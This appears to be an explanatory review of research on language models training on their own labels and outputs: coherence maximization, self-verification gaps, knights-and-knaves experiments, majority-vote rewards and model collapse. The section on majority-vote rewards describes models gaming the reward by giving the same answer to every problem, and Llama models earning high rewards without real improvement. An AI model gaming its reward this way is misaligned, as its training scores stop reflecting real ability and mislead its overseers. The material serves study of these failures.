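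The third test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method should give the solutions extreme scores, since each is right or wrong, and give the opinions, which have no right answer, scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A perfect method would approach 100%, and one that treated both kinds of claim alike would get 50%. All the methods came in below 60%, even those that were good at mathematics.

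Combining many patterns in the activations, or adding easy questions with known answers, sometimes helped. No method was reliable on any of the three challenges.

### The outside input that remains

ICM comes close to a closed loop, but outside input still reaches the process in several ways.

The text used to train the base model is by far the largest source of outside input. On TruthfulQA, ICM matched correct labels with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but fell moderately short with the 8-billion-parameter one, as one would expect if the method can only bring out what a model has already learned. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the whole process partly supervised, with the supervision hidden in the base model.

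The task description is fresh input, because it specifies which of the many patterns in the data the model should look for. The consistency rule also comes from people. When Wen and colleagues removed it on Alpaca, the search almost always ended with the same label for every claim. People can get such a rule wrong. For example, one TruthfulQA question asks for cities with less rainfall than Boston, and many cities qualify, so two different answers can both be true. The rule still helped on TruthfulQA, but only moderately.

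The choice of questions also provides information. Each pair of blog posts had one male and one female author, so the rule that only one post can be the man's was always correct. A developer who collected pairs of posts without knowing who wrote them could not rely on that rule. Someone also has to decide when to stop and how to set constants such as α. Wen and colleagues adjusted α by watching how fast the search ran, without looking at correct answers. But in Qiu and colleagues' small-model test, using an answer key to choose the best round of each run would have added about ten points to the final accuracy.

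Except when an answer key is used in this way, none of this new input shows whether a particular answer is right. Correct labels for 2,560 true-or-false claims can contain up to 2,560 bits of information. ICM replaced them with a description and a rule that each fit in a sentence, and lost about one percentage point of accuracy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

These results therefore count most heavily against the claim that a system cannot become coherent without outside input if "outside input" means new information about which of its answers are correct. The search starts from eight random labels and ends with a set of labels that predict one another and contain few contradictions. Step 3 removes contradictions from the labels, but Wen and colleagues measured how accurate the trained models were, not how consistent their answers were with one another. A critic could also count the task description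 and the consistency rule as outside input.

The results also count against the stricter claim that coherence is no evidence of truth without fresh input. On GSM8K, TruthfulQA and author gender, the most coherent labels were mostly true, although nobody had told the model which ones were. This is consistent with the original claim, because the model drew on abundant past input to produce those labels. The poems and the professor's answers show that coherent labels can easily be wrong when past input does not single out the right pattern.

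The results favour the sceptic on certification. Wen and colleagues relied on correct labels to show that ICM worked, but developers would most want such a method where no one has those labels. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. A method that had learned to track something other than lawbreaking could still produce labels that fitted together well, and its failure might go unnoticed until it did serious harm.

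## Repeated training on a model's own output

Internal coherence maximization usually ends with one round of training on labels the model chose itself. A developer could repeat the process by having the improved model choose new labels and training it on those. The gains may build on one another if each round makes the model better at judging its own answers, but its mistakes may build up instead if each round also reinforces them.

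Papers on "self-improvement" often describe systems that use outside input. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) calls its framework a "closed-loop lifecycle", but the framework can include teacher models, verifiers and reward models, as long as people don't have to step in once it is running. Results from such systems don't show what a model can do alone, because a verifier that runs code, for example, may supply information that the model lacks.

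### Judging answers and producing them

Many closed loops repeat three steps. The model writes several answers to each question, judges them, and trains on the ones it approves. Suppose 40% of its answers are right, and it approves 70% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 28 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so about 61% of the answers it trains on are right. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the difference, here 21 percentage points, the generation-verification gap:

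gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

One round of training raises accuracy by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the new model loses by imitating the approved answers imperfectly. The gap is zero if the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if the model always gives the same answer to a question, because there is nothing to choose between.

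Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of several families. On GSM8K and MATH, nearly every method of judging answers failed to give the smallest models a useful gap. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital will probably rely on the same faulty memory when it checks its answer. In Sudoku, by contrast, checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it approved were correct. The 7-billion-parameter version had no gap on these puzzles, which suggests that easy checking helps only if the model can do it.

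Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between recognising and producing answers for facts too. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it before they lost the ability to recognise it. This need not conflict with the trivia result. The gap was widest for facts that a model had seen too few times to recall, and the main tests gave the models right and wrong answers to judge. In a closed loop the model has to produce the answers itself, so a model that would recognise "Hoibalbali" but never writes it has no right answer to approve.

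Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences to give different answers, without stating that the old answers were wrong. The models began to produce the new answers but kept confirming the old ones. Where a question has only one right answer, the new outside input introduced a contradiction.

When Song and colleagues repeated the loop on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gains diminished rapidly. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. A wrong answer that has passed a model's check once is likely to pass again, and training makes the model produce it more often. Later versions were also less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts, so training had apparently removed some rare correct answers.

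### Knights and knaves

Running the same training with and without an answer key can measure what a closed loop lacks. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, Bob would be a knight and his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight. So Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder to find.

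In the basic closed loop, a model wrote eight answers to each puzzle. The same model, instructed to act as a critic, then judged each answer 16 times. An answer that passed at least 60% of these judgments counted as good, and one that failed at least 60% counted as bad. Training then raised the probability of good answers relative to bad ones. In the oracle version, an answer key replaced the critic.

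The models were usually trained on puzzles with two or three people and then tested on puzzles with two to eight. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Closed loop | With answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| One round | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| One round, with revisions based on the critic's comments | 42.2 | – |
| Three rounds on the same puzzles | 44.1 | – |
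| Puzzles with 2–3 people, then with 4–5 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

In matched comparisons, the key added about 6 points in one round and 8.5 in two. Comparing the first closed round with the best oracle result would exaggerate the key's value, because the oracle result took two rounds and included harder puzzles.

The key mattered most in the second round. A model that trained in a closed loop on the easier puzzles and then with the key on the harder ones also reached 53.3%, so having the key for the easier puzzles added nothing. A model that had the key only for the easier puzzles reached 48.0% at best. The closed loop could replace the key on puzzles where the model was already fairly good, but not on those it usually got wrong.

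Results for one round varied greatly between models:

| Model | Before training | Best closed loop | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12B model almost closed the gap, but the comparison favours the closed loop. In the closed loop, the model could revise its answers after reading the critic's comments, while the answer key was used only to sort first attempts. A fairer test would combine the key with revision. The closed-loop figures also come from the best of several versions with different pass marks for the critic, and identifying the best version requires an answer key. For the 1B model, three of the four pass marks lowered accuracy.

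Before training, the critics were surprisingly bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Qi and colleagues gave the 4B critic 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and it approved 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones. After one round of training, it approved 31 right answers and 9 wrong ones. The 1B critic approved 16 right and 15 wrong answers before training, and 18 right and 11 wrong after. So a training loop can improve a weak critic, at least on puzzles like these, which came from the training set. Revision also risked spoiling right answers. The 4B model started with 59 right answers out of 100, and one round of revision spoiled 12 of them and fixed 27 of the 41 wrong ones.

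Qi and colleagues think that closed loops mostly make a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Over three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The puzzles are not ideal for showing this because a puzzle with three people has only eight possible answers, so 32 random guesses would include the right one almost 99% of the time. The pattern was the same for the mathematics problems in MATH-500, which are much harder to guess. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.3%, while the figure for 32 attempts stayed at about 94%. There are no matching figures for training with the answer key, so we can't tell whether correct labels would have done more to extend the range of problems the model can solve.

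The gains were also smaller when Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on OpenThoughts3, a varied collection that includes proofs and open-ended science questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on problems involving tables, but did not rise on GSM8K. Increasing the training examples from 20,000 to 40,000 brought little further improvement and lowered some scores.

In a one-round comparison, only the source of the labels changes, so the experiment isolates what correct labels add. It does not set a limit on what all closed loops can achieve, because the models were small, the loops ran for at most three rounds, and other ways of using a model's judgments might work better. People also wrote the critic's instructions to look for invalid assumptions and missed cases. The experiment measured accuracy, not whether the models' answers became more consistent with one another.

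### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

A model can train on its own output without a critic by using majority votes to set the reward. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most common one earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. Reinforcement learning then raised the expected reward, and the process repeated on the next problems.

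For a while this worked about as well as rewards from an answer key. At its peak, the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on was roughly double its starting level. But on DAPO, a large and difficult training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. The rewards jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

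The optimisation had worked correctly. A model that answers "7" to every problem can earn the maximum reward for each of its 32 answers without doing any mathematics, because the answers all agree.

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers can reinforce a mistake even when those answers still depend on the question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) argues that this training drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to a question towards 100%, whether or not it is right. A model that answers 17 × 24 with 418 in 60% of its attempts and 408, the correct answer, in the other 40% would end up always answering 418. Accuracy rises early on because the likeliest answer is right for many questions, and the model stops making occasional mistakes on them.

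The model that always answers "7" is perfectly self-consistent by the measure these rewards use, but its answers contradict one another. If 3 + 4 and 3 + 5 are both 7, then 4 equals 5. The rewards don't detect this because they only compare repeated answers to the same question. Rewording the question wouldn't expose the contradiction either, since the model would still answer "7". A rule relating the two sums would expose it. Internal coherence maximization similarly needed a rule against contradictions to stop it from giving every claim the same label.

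Later studies have reproduced the pattern. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports an early rise and a later fall with every setting tested. The rewards kept growing but matched correctness less and less often. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a milder collapse, in which the model's reasoning stayed fairly orderly but ended in a wrong, repeatable answer. Its scores on programming and general knowledge hardly changed, whereas rewarding a model for its confidence did wider damage.

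Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, were enough to find roughly the best moment to stop. These answers never entered the training. They only certified that the model was still improving.
- **Freezing the votes.** The original model voted once on every problem, and its choices became permanent labels. Always answering "7" then earns a reward only where the original model chose "7". Training was stable and about as successful as before, so holding new votes at each step had added little.
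- **Using easier problems.** The researchers kept the third of the problems on which the original model agreed with itself most, which they could identify without an answer key. The model kept improving for much longer.

Two of these remedies need no correct answers, which counts against the idea that a closed loop must soon collapse. They make the loop less self-referential or limit it to problems where the votes are usually right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a newer safeguard, TTRL-Guard, meant to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched, though the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

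Whether such training helps seems to depend on the data the model was trained on earlier. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, compared Qwen and Llama models when labels were few, noisy or replaced by signals from the model itself. Qwen models improved on mathematics and science, which their original training had covered well, but did worse on puzzles about graphs. Llama models quickly learned to earn high rewards without getting much better at new problems, and they often reached right answers through steps that did not support those answers. After more training on mathematical text and on worked examples with explicit reasoning, a small Llama model improved in all three conditions.

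### Model collapse

A model trained repeatedly on its own output can lose diversity even if the training rewards no kind of output over another. Suppose each generation learns only from 100 samples of the previous generation's output, and produces each kind of output as often as it appeared in those samples. Diversity here is the chance that two random outputs differ. Two outputs from the new generation have a 1 in 100 chance of copying the same sample, which makes them identical. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ as often as any two outputs from the previous generation. Expected diversity therefore falls by 1% each generation, and after 100 generations it is about 37% of its original value (0.99¹⁰⁰).

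If the first model answers "tea" and "coffee" equally often, two of its answers differ half the time. A hundred generations later, two answers from the same model differ about 18% of the time on average. Neither answer has an advantage, so averaged over many runs, each one's share stays at 50%. But in any one run, chance pushes the shares away from the middle, and an answer that disappears from a sample cannot come back. Eventually only one answer is left. Geneticists call this process genetic drift, in which a small population loses variety by chance.

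Rare outputs disappear first. An output that makes up 1% of what the model writes has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100 samples. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 samples per generation, the model would keep about 99% of its diversity after 100 generations.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models and other generative models degrade in this way when each is trained on the previous one's output. They called this model collapse and found that the models lost the uncommon parts of the original data first. Real models also make errors when they learn from samples, which the tea and coffee example leaves out.

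Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the original data and adding each generation's output to it prevents the worst of this. In the worked case, if every generation learns from the 100 original texts together with 100 new samples, expected diversity levels off at about 99.7% of its starting value, because the originals restore whatever chance removes. The system needs no new information about the world, but it must keep the original texts, which are past input.

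In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study when a generator's own output would mislead it even if genuine data kept arriving. In their game, an opponent secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals valid sentences one at a time. The generator succeeds if, after some point, it writes only valid sentences that it has not yet seen. With replay, the opponent may also feed back anything the generator has written, including its mistakes, without marking it as the generator's.

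The generator could ignore every sentence that it recognises as its own. But the opponent can wait until the generator has guessed a valid sentence and only then reveal it as a genuine example, so ignoring such sentences can mean ignoring real evidence. How much replay hurts depends on what the generator has to achieve:

| What the generator must do | Effect of replay |
|---|---|
| Succeed after a fixed number of examples, whatever the language | None, and it needs no extra examples |
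| Succeed after a number that may depend on the language | Can make an achievable task impossible, even if the languages can be put in a numbered list |
| Succeed eventually | None if the languages can be put in a numbered list, but can make success impossible for larger collections |
| Eventually name a language in the collection that contains only valid sentences | Can make success impossible even with finitely many languages |

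The first result relies on a generator that limits what it writes at the start, so that its own sentences cannot be mistaken for a long run of new evidence. Racca and colleagues compare such methods to watermarking and data cleaning. Their theorems assume an opponent that is as unhelpful as the rules permit, and they concern writing valid sentences, not keeping a variety of them. The theorems therefore neither confirm nor refute the calculation about diversity, but they do show that learning from one's own output is not always harmful.

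### Loops with an exact checker

A small program can check any answer to a knights-and-knaves puzzle by testing whether the proposed identities make every knight's statement true and every knave's false. Since each puzzle has only one solution, this does the same job as the answer key. The program would reject all 50 wrong answers, including the 21 that the 4B critic had approved. So the 8.5 points that the key added in two rounds also measure what an exact checker would add, and nobody would have to solve the puzzles to build one.

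In the earlier example, where 40% of a model's answers were right, its own judgment raised the share of right answers in the training set to 61%. An exact checker would raise it to 100%. The checker would not help with a problem if all the model's attempts failed, because it recognises right answers but does not produce them. But once training has improved the model, it may solve some of those problems, and the checker will still reject every wrong answer.

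A code runner can play the same role on a much wider range of tasks. "Absolute Zero" (2025) describes a system in which a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them, while a program runs the code to check both the problems and the answers. People supply neither. A model that always answered "7" would soon fail, because the code would return something else.

It is unclear how much the code runner adds in Absolute Zero. Qi and colleagues tested a released version, which scored 84.0% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model trained in their own closed loop scored 90.6%. These scores don't show whether the code runner helped or harmed, because Absolute Zero started from a base model, whereas the closed-loop model had already been fine-tuned and scored 90.2% before the loop began. Measuring the code runner's contribution would require training the same model on the same problems with and without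 it, as in the knights-and-knaves experiment.

Proof checkers such as Lean allow the same kind of loop in mathematics, with the model training on those of its proofs that the checker accepts. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof this way, and it solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad after people had translated them into Lean. The translation has to be accurate because the checker tests only whether a proof establishes the formal statement. If that statement leaves out a condition of the original problem, the checker may accept a valid proof of something else, and the model will then train on that proof.
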